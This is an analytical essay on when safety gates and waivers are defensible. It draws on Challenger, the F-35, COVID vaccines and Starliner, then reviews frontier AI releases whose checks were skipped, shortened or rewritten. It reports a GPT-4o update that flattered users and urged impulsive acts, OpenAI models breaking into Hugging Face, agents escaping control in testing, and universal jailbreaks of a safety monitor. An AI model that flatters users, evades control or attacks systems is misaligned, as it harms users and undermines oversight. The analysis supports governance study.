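Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's team left the call to confer. A Thiokol executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then returned to the call and recommended launching. Lund later testified that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". At an ordinary readiness review, Thiokol would have had to show that its booster was safe, so the call reversed the burden of proof. No safety representative took part because, as the commission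 put it, nobody thought to invite one.

The reversal mattered because the evidence was ambiguous. The commission's table of earlier flights shows erosion or escaping gas on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder. Eight of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered had such damage. But all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure may itself have caused damage. Seven of the 11 warmer flights after that change were also damaged. Three ground firings between 40°F and 49°F had shown no damage. These figures couldn't prove that a launch at around freezing would fail, but they were even further from showing that it would be safe, because no shuttle had flown in such cold.

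### Normalization of deviance

The commission blamed poor communication and a flawed decision process. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the commission believed that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, including the procedure for waiving a launch constraint. At first, engineers saw any erosion as a departure from the design. They analysed it, found a reason it was tolerable and flew again. The successful flight made that amount of damage seem normal, so they judged the next, slightly worse case against a lower standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On the eve of the launch, the engineers were also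 worried about the cold but lacked the numerical proof usually expected in NASA's culture.

Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, objected that a cultural explanation hides the use of power. The engineers who knew most about the joint opposed the launch, and managers who wanted to fly overruled them. This is a good objection to Vaughan's theory as an account of the final evening, because people who had stopped seeing the danger wouldn't have argued for hours against launching. Her theory better explains the three years before, when nobody had to overrule anyone to keep the flights going.

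After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators found that NASA had a similar history of accepting damage from falling foam. This supports Vaughan's idea, but it isn't independent confirmation because she helped write their report.

The theory also doesn't distinguish normalization from learning. Engineers often discover that an anomaly is harmless, and they would never finish anything if they stopped for each one. One practical test is whether they can explain why the anomaly happens and predict how bad it will get. At Marshall and Thiokol, the damage kept appearing in new places, including on the second ring, which should have cast doubt on the explanation. An AI developer that has tolerated misbehaviour in one model could apply the same test before accepting it in the next.

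### Weapons programmes and the F-35

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has spent decades studying what happens when weapons programmes pass milestones without the necessary knowledge. It recommends that a programme have mature technologies when development begins, a stable design with at least 90% of engineering drawings finished by about the midpoint, and factory processes under control when production starts.

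In 2006 the GAO assessed 52 programmes. Development costs had grown by an average of 4.8% over the first full estimate in programmes that began development with mature technologies, and by 34.9% in those that began with immature ones. The cost of each unit, including its share of development, had risen by less than 1% in the first group and by nearly 27% in the second.

In 2008 the GAO reported that 95 major programmes were running an average of 21 months late and that their total costs had grown by 26%. None of the 72 programmes it examined in detail had met all the recommended standards at the right times. The GAO could therefore compare programmes with more or less of the required knowledge, but it had no programmes that had followed its advice throughout.

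These comparisons don't prove that waiting would have saved the money. Programmes with immature technologies are often the most ambitious, and might have overrun even if they had waited. The GAO also measured growth against each programme's own first estimate, so optimistic managers who both underestimated the cost and started too early could produce the same pattern. Still, the difference is large, and there is an obvious way for early starts to cause it, because engineers who discover a problem late have to redo more work. The figures concern money and time, so they support stricter spending gates more directly than stricter safety gates.

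The F-35 fighter shows what can happen when production overlaps with testing. The Pentagon began buying production aircraft in 2007, only months after the first test aircraft had flown, because it expected computer simulations to catch most of the design's faults. Flight tests then revealed many more than expected, and Lockheed Martin had to modify aircraft it had already built. In 2013 the GAO reported an expected cost of about $1.7 billion for the modifications. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, had already called the early start "acquisition malpractice".

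The overlap did more harm by weakening the later gates than through the repair bill, which was less than half of 1% of the roughly $400 billion that the Pentagon then expected to spend on developing and buying the aircraft. The Pentagon formally approved full-rate production in March 2024, when Lockheed Martin had delivered about 1,000 aircraft and several countries' air forces depended on them. By then, a refusal could have slowed the programme but hardly ended it. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it held its release review after customers had built products on an early version of the model.

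### Why the overlap worked for COVID-19 vaccines

During the pandemic in 2020, vaccine developers also combined or overlapped the phases of their trials and made doses while the trials were still running. A company would normally wait for good trial results before paying for large-scale production. Governments bore much of the financial risk. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid for factories and ordered hundreds of millions of doses of vaccines that might not work.

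Regulators kept a separate gate before the public could receive the vaccines. In June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would expect a vaccine to reduce the risk of disease by at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. In October it added that at least half of trial participants should have been followed for two months after their last dose. This follow-up condition made authorisation before the November election very unlikely. The White House had delayed its release, but the FDA published it anyway in a document for its outside advisers.

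Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had about 44,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. Neither the participants nor the staff treating them knew who had received the vaccine. By the main analysis, 170 people had developed COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose, eight in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The FDA's outside advisers discussed the results in public before the agency authorised the vaccine on 11 December.

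Money already committed to other vaccines did not get them through the gate. The European Union had ordered 225 million doses from the German company CureVac, which withdrew its vaccine after it proved only 48% effective. At a Baltimore factory that the US government had funded, contamination ruined enough Johnson & Johnson vaccine for up to 15 million doses, and none of it was given to patients. AstraZeneca's US trial stopped for more than six weeks in 2020 while investigators examined a participant's illness.

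With the vaccines, unlike the F-35, governments moved the spending gate forward but left the safety gate in place. Unused vaccines could be discarded, whereas the Pentagon had aircraft in service that needed repair. The organisation that judged the vaccine evidence hadn't paid for the factories, and governments had backed several vaccines, so rejecting one wouldn't end the programme.

The FDA accepted less evidence than it would normally want. Two months of follow-up couldn't show how long protection would last, and the trials were too small to detect very rare side effects. In April 2021 US authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six people developed a dangerous type of blood clot, out of about 6.8 million who had received it. Use resumed ten days later with a warning. Accepting less evidence was defensible because thousands of people were dying each day, the FDA had stated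 in advance what it would accept, and health authorities were watching for side effects and could stop the vaccinations.

Russia, by contrast, approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trial had begun. The vaccine's reported efficacy in that trial was about 92%, but this result doesn't justify the decision, because nobody knew it when Russia approved the vaccine.

AI developers can copy only part of the vaccine model. Buying chips before the evidence is ready resembles building a vaccine factory early, since both mainly put money at risk. A training run can also put people outside the company at risk. A developer that overlaps a safety review with the training run it is supposed to authorise is repeating the F-35 programme's overlap of testing and production.

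### Starliner's two gates

In NASA's recent experience with Boeing's Starliner capsule, one gate held and another should have but didn't. NASA had paid both Boeing and SpaceX to develop spacecraft so that astronauts could still reach the International Space Station if one was grounded.

Thrusters failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026) that investigators had often stopped at the direct cause or accepted the failure as "an unexplained anomaly". Tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might exceed the temperatures they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to the investigation report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*.

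Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. Five thrusters stopped working as it approached the station, and it could not move forward to dock until four of them recovered. Emily B (2026) explains in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that heat had partly vaporised the oxidiser, which the thrusters need to burn their fuel, and had made poorly held valve seals bulge into the oxidiser's path. This was the heat problem that NASA had left unresolved before the crewed flight.

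NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should return in the same capsule. After 11 weeks of tests and analysis, it decided to bring Starliner back empty. NASA (2024) explained that "the uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. NASA held this gate because evidence was missing, although nobody had shown that the return would fail.

Starliner landed safely that September, but a different thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one that could do the same job. If that one had also failed, any crew aboard would have died, so the safe landing doesn't show that NASA had been too cautious.

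The decision was harder than NASA made it sound in its announcement. Some interviewees told the investigators they felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others described shouting in meetings. Constant deadlines had also worn people down before the crewed launch. The programme had spent 41 months of the previous five years within six months of a scheduled launch date.

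The second spacecraft affected the two gates in opposite ways. NASA acknowledged that its wish to have two working providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, since that goal gave managers a reason to keep Starliner going. After the thrusters failed, however, SpaceX's capsule gave NASA another way to bring the astronauts home, although waiting for it extended their stay from about eight days to more than nine months. AI developers can keep a similar alternative by leaving an older model in service, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

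NASA was slow to examine its own mistakes. The programme investigated itself at first, and an independent team started work only in February 2025. A year later, NASA reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, with costs of about $200 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Isaacman said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the causes, fully qualified the propulsion system and carried out the appropriate recommendations.

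This new gate has changed the schedule. In early 2026, NASA was still considering a crewed flight by the end of the year. It now plans an uncrewed flight first, currently set for January 2027, and a crewed one in 2028, after further safety redesigns. Emily B reports that Boeing is also redesigning the valve part that helped cause the failures, and expects to finish before the crewed flight. If the new part isn't ready for the uncrewed flight, its first spaceflight will carry astronauts. NASA could qualify the part through ground tests, but those tests would have to reproduce the heat of a real flight, which Starliner's earlier testing didn't do well enough.

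### When a waiver is defensible

These cases suggest six conditions for going ahead with incomplete evidence or an unmet criterion. Some involved no formal waiver, but the people in charge faced the same choice.

| Condition | A case without it | A case with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the project can refuse | Mulloy waived his own project's launch constraint | The FDA judged vaccines that other agencies had paid for |
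| The people who make the final decision know about the problem | Challenger's senior managers didn't know about the six waivers | The FDA's advisers discussed Pfizer's results in public |
| Engineers understand the fault and can predict its limits | NASA flew a crew with Starliner's heat problem unresolved | Investigators examined a participant's illness before AstraZeneca's US trial resumed |
| The people who want to proceed have the burden of proof | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the booster would fail | NASA kept astronauts off Starliner because experts couldn't agree that it was safe |
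| The project can stop later without great harm | The F-35 had about 1,000 aircraft in customers' hands before full-rate approval | Governments could throw away vaccines that failed |
| The waiver ends on a date or after one use | The 1983 waiver for the booster joint was still in force when Challenger launched | NASA's urgent waivers cover one operation for a specific period |

A developer shouldn't treat meeting five of these six conditions as a pass. If it can't reverse the next stage, as when it publishes a model's weights, an expiry date is useless and a waiver is very hard to justify. If it can reverse the stage within hours, it can reasonably accept a less complete explanation of the fault, as long as somebody is watching for that fault.

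Repeated waivers need their own rule, because each of the six for the booster joint may have looked reasonable compared with the one before. An AI developer could allow one waiver of a given safety criterion and require any second request to go to the board with the full waiver history. The board would then have to either enforce the criterion or openly change it.

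## AI releases whose checks were skipped, shortened, overruled or rewritten

NASA records its waivers on signed forms that investigators can read years later. Frontier AI developers rarely publish anything comparable, so outsiders usually learn about a weakened gate from a former employee, a missing document or the company's own account.

Some companies released a model without running a check they had promised. Others allowed too little time for the check, released the model despite doubts the check raised, or rewrote the criterion at about the time it would have applied. A few of these cases are still allegations that the developer disputes.

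### Skipped checks

By 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before release. Microsoft then tested in India a version of Bing that used an early form of GPT-4, months before OpenAI released that model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft hadn't waited for the board's approval. Microsoft denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that small tests had included results from an early GPT-4 and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

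Kokotajlo said the board found out about the breach from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop the wider launch. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, one of OpenAI's directors heard about the breach from an employee, shortly after a long board meeting at which the chief executive hadn't mentioned it.

The safety board could not enforce its rule in practice, because Microsoft already had the model and could run it without anyone's permission. A developer that shares a model with a partner could avoid this by withholding the weights, or the key that unlocks them, until the board has approved the release.

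In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without one on 25 March 2025. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. Google published a short report about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking similar commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

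Google opened the model to the public within days, so the word "experimental" didn't limit who could use it. If a company can avoid a gate by renaming the stage, the gate needs to be defined by how many people have access.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a safety report. It had promised less than Google. In Seoul it had agreed to publish a safety framework and be open about how it carried the framework out, but not specifically to report on each model. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published results on 20 August, at about the same time as its finished framework, which it had originally promised for May. Grok 4 had therefore been public for six weeks before xAI finished writing the rules.

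For those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether a model had passed or failed its tests. The missing reports don't prove that either company skipped the tests, and neither has identified any resulting harm.

### Shortened testing

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, was an early test of the process. *The Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had sent launch party invitations before knowing whether the model was safe to release. One employee told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the preparedness team said the week had been long enough to complete the tests but that the company was rethinking its approach.

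OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that staff had nine days for the tests, and that an analysis after the launch put the model above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The safety report that OpenAI published in August rated the model "medium", which the framework allowed for release.

These accounts come mostly from anonymous staff. If they are right about the party, OpenAI planned to celebrate on a fixed date whatever the results were, when it should have used a gate instead of a deadline.

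Testing times seem to have kept shrinking. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 model before its planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said it had relatively little time.

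OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. An automated test can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks, so the number of days is a crude measure of how thorough the testing was. It is a better measure when people are testing without yet knowing what to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A company that shortens its testing could answer the criticism by listing the tests it dropped and the ones it ran faster.

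### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

The best-documented failure is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this behaviour could endanger users' mental health and explains how the update passed the company's checks.

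Before an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff talked to the model at length in what they called "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran safety evaluations, followed by an A/B test, in which it gave a small group of users the new version and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

Only some of these checks could stop a launch. The safety evaluations could, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear), and researchers were studying related problems, but the release process did not include a test for it.

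The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

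The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly raised. OpenAI had only these impressions as grounds for holding the update, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

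OpenAI gave the user ratings too much weight. It had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on them, so a model that had learned to please people would pass because of that fault. The A/B test and the training signal both missed the same problem, like the overlapping tests in the earlier invented example. The testers' impressions didn't depend on those ratings, which made them more valuable than their vagueness suggested.

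OpenAI's decision to release the update despite testers' concerns was easier to defend at the time than it is now. A company that held every update because somebody disliked its tone would release very little. But a short hold would have done almost no harm, since the previous version was working well, and OpenAI could have asked the testers to spend a few more days finding out what felt wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff tried to reduce the misbehavior by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reversed a general release in less than a week, but it couldn't take back the advice people had already received.

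OpenAI then promised to formally treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised that someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to offer some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it concluded that no launch was "small".

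The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is the most important of these changes because it gives the testers' judgement some force. But the criterion is incomplete, since OpenAI didn't specify how serious an objection has to be or who may overrule it. The same leaders could weigh the same doubts against good numbers and launch again. A stricter rule would let expert testers trigger a short hold, during which the team would have to explain the problem or show that there wasn't one.

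OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's behaviour, which is some evidence that behaviour can now stop a release at the company. That fits the 2025 promise, although OpenAI may have had other reasons.

In November 2025, two legal groups also filed seven lawsuits over GPT-4o in California, including wrongful death claims. They allege that OpenAI knowingly released the model too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards support. Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, in a suit announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.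 These allegations concern GPT-4o or ChatGPT in general, so they don't show that the April update harmed anyone.

### Rewritten criteria

A company can also pass a gate by changing the criterion. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that limited the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects against theft of the weights of models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Until then, the only company insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated attackers under a state's control. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the standard for the first time.

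Anthropic called this a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the company had quietly lowered the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

The narrower standard may be reasonable in itself, because it is very hard to stop a skilled employee with legitimate access to the weights from stealing them. Anthropic also published the old and new wording side by side, and it applied the standard as a precaution, before it had established that Opus 4 needed it. But if Anthropic couldn't meet the old wording, the honest choices were to delay the release or openly waive the requirement. Outsiders can't tell from the change log whether it could have met the old wording. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of the weights.

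Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more than once. In March 2025 it split the threshold into a lower one, for models that could fully automate entry-level research work, and a higher one, for models that could dramatically speed up AI development. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it dropped the lower threshold, in the same rewrite that removed its commitment to pause.

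Anthropic addressed the doubt about Opus 4.6 by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk on the day it announced its judgement. It had already promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report gave the public some of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, but the rule making such an analysis a condition for going ahead had disappeared.

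Anthropic then had to correct the higher threshold within weeks. It referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI's overall capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified the first meaning and called the edit a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy.

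The two meanings can give very different results. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, so a company could double its researchers' productivity and still be below the threshold. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain.

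Anthropic would also have to find that the new rate was double the fastest rate it had seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models, and it would have to be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase. The clearer wording is better than the ambiguous one and may be what Anthropic always meant, but it makes the threshold harder to reach than the other reading would have.

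In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported four small lapses. The review shows how such lapses can lead to looser rules.

| What the policy called for | What Anthropic reported | What it did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | It finished the latest ones three days late | It extended the interval to six months |
| Particular placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | It used other tasks without updating the policy | It clarified the policy |
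| Tests that bring out a model's full ability | Some lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and counting the best | It began tracking such gaps |
| A safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in training scale | In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the margin | It noted in the policy that its methods couldn't predict the margin confidently |

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay, which gave staff time to improve the tests. The weak testing techniques are more worrying because they can make a dangerous model look safe. However, Anthropic had disclosed them in its internal report and thought a serious underestimate was unlikely.

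In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the policy. Bad rules should change, and the three-month interval may have been a bad rule. But if a company usually responds to a breach by changing the rule, its staff will learn that the rule is negotiable.

Other companies may have done the same less visibly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from weakening if a company publishes no change log. Anthropic publishes one, which makes it easier to criticise than a company that edits its policy silently.

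### Disputes under California law

The first public dispute over a developer's duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework began in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

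OpenAI denied breaking the law. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, had called the company's framework "ambiguous". OpenAI explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and a spokesperson said the Safety Advisory Group agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

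OpenAI treated missing evidence in opposite ways in the same document. It labeled the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level, even though it couldn't prove the model had reached it. For autonomy, it acknowledged that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes, but it left the safeguards off because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous enough to need them.

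Some evidence supported the opposite conclusion. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still making new findings after tens of hours of work.

The practical danger may have been small. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, and the results suggested that it had little tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found low rates of deceptive behaviour, although the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors. But OpenAI reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened, and accepted that this monitoring wouldn't have been adequate as a formal safeguard for internal use. In July, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which shows that the framework's concern about such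 behaviour was justified.

The system card also describes two red-teaming campaigns, using earlier models, in which outside testers and others attacked the monitor that screens cybersecurity requests. They spent 1,375 hours searching for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones. In a decision that drew less attention, OpenAI judged these "not blocking" and chose to fix them later. It argued that such methods would be hard for attackers to discover, and that its account monitoring could still catch anyone who did.

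The first reason is weak because the UK AI Security Institute had developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, though its testers are more skilled than most attackers. An unfixed universal jailbreak would have required a hold under the criterion proposed earlier for general release. OpenAI hadn't adopted that criterion, so its own rules allowed it to use its judgement in releasing the model.

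The Midas Project made further allegations in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, sets risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and the company committed to placing each new model in a tier for each category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). OpenAI did publish evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

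OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. It may have assigned the tiers internally, but outsiders can't check which safeguards it had to apply without seeing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation under SB 53 is still legally unclear, so even a correct account of the facts might not settle either dispute.

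California doesn't seem to have taken public action under SB 53 over either complaint by early December. The state opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena that month (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It has since sued OpenAI over the attack. SB 53 didn't cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and the state relies instead on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

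The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state seeks court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). By then, OpenAI had made the security changes described earlier.

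The suit could make voluntary gates more important. If California wins, a company could be liable for advertising a promise and then breaking it, even if the promise isn't in the framework it writes for SB 53.

### What the cases can show

These cases reveal ways in which gates fail, but they can't show how often. The table lists how each one became public.

| Case | What happened to the gate | How outsiders found out |
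|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Skipped | A former OpenAI employee, then Microsoft's confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | Safety report missing at release | Journalists and researchers noticed the gap |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Shortened, according to staff | Anonymous employees |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' doubts overruled | Users' complaints, then OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic's evaluation lapses, 2024 | Late or incomplete, followed by rule changes | Anthropic's own review |
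| Anthropic's security standard, 2025, and research threshold, 2026 | Rewritten | Anthropic's change log |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Safeguards allegedly skipped | A watchdog compared OpenAI's documents |

Nobody outside the companies knows how many gates they passed properly in the same years, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. Ranking the companies by how often they appear in the table would also be a mistake. Anthropic appears partly because it publishes its lapses and revisions, and OpenAI partly because so many journalists and former employees watch it, while a developer with no framework can't appear for breaking one.

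Failures that ordinary users can see are also more likely to enter the record. Millions of people could notice that ChatGPT had started flattering them, but the public might never learn of a failed gate before internal deployment. According to Xinhua, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Not all of these incidents were gate failures, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for withholding some of them.

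None of the releases is known to have caused a catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence that the missing checks were unnecessary, because many of the checks were for rare and extreme harms. Hindsight can also make a decision to release look worse than it was. The April 2025 update looks like an obvious mistake because it failed, but OpenAI may have overruled similar doubts about other updates that turned out well.

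More cases may now reach the authorities. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers may not stop certain employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, or punish them for doing so. Those reports may not become public, and they will still cover only some of the cases that worried somebody. To estimate how often gates fail, an auditor would need a company's complete record of gate decisions over several years, including the ones nobody complained about.
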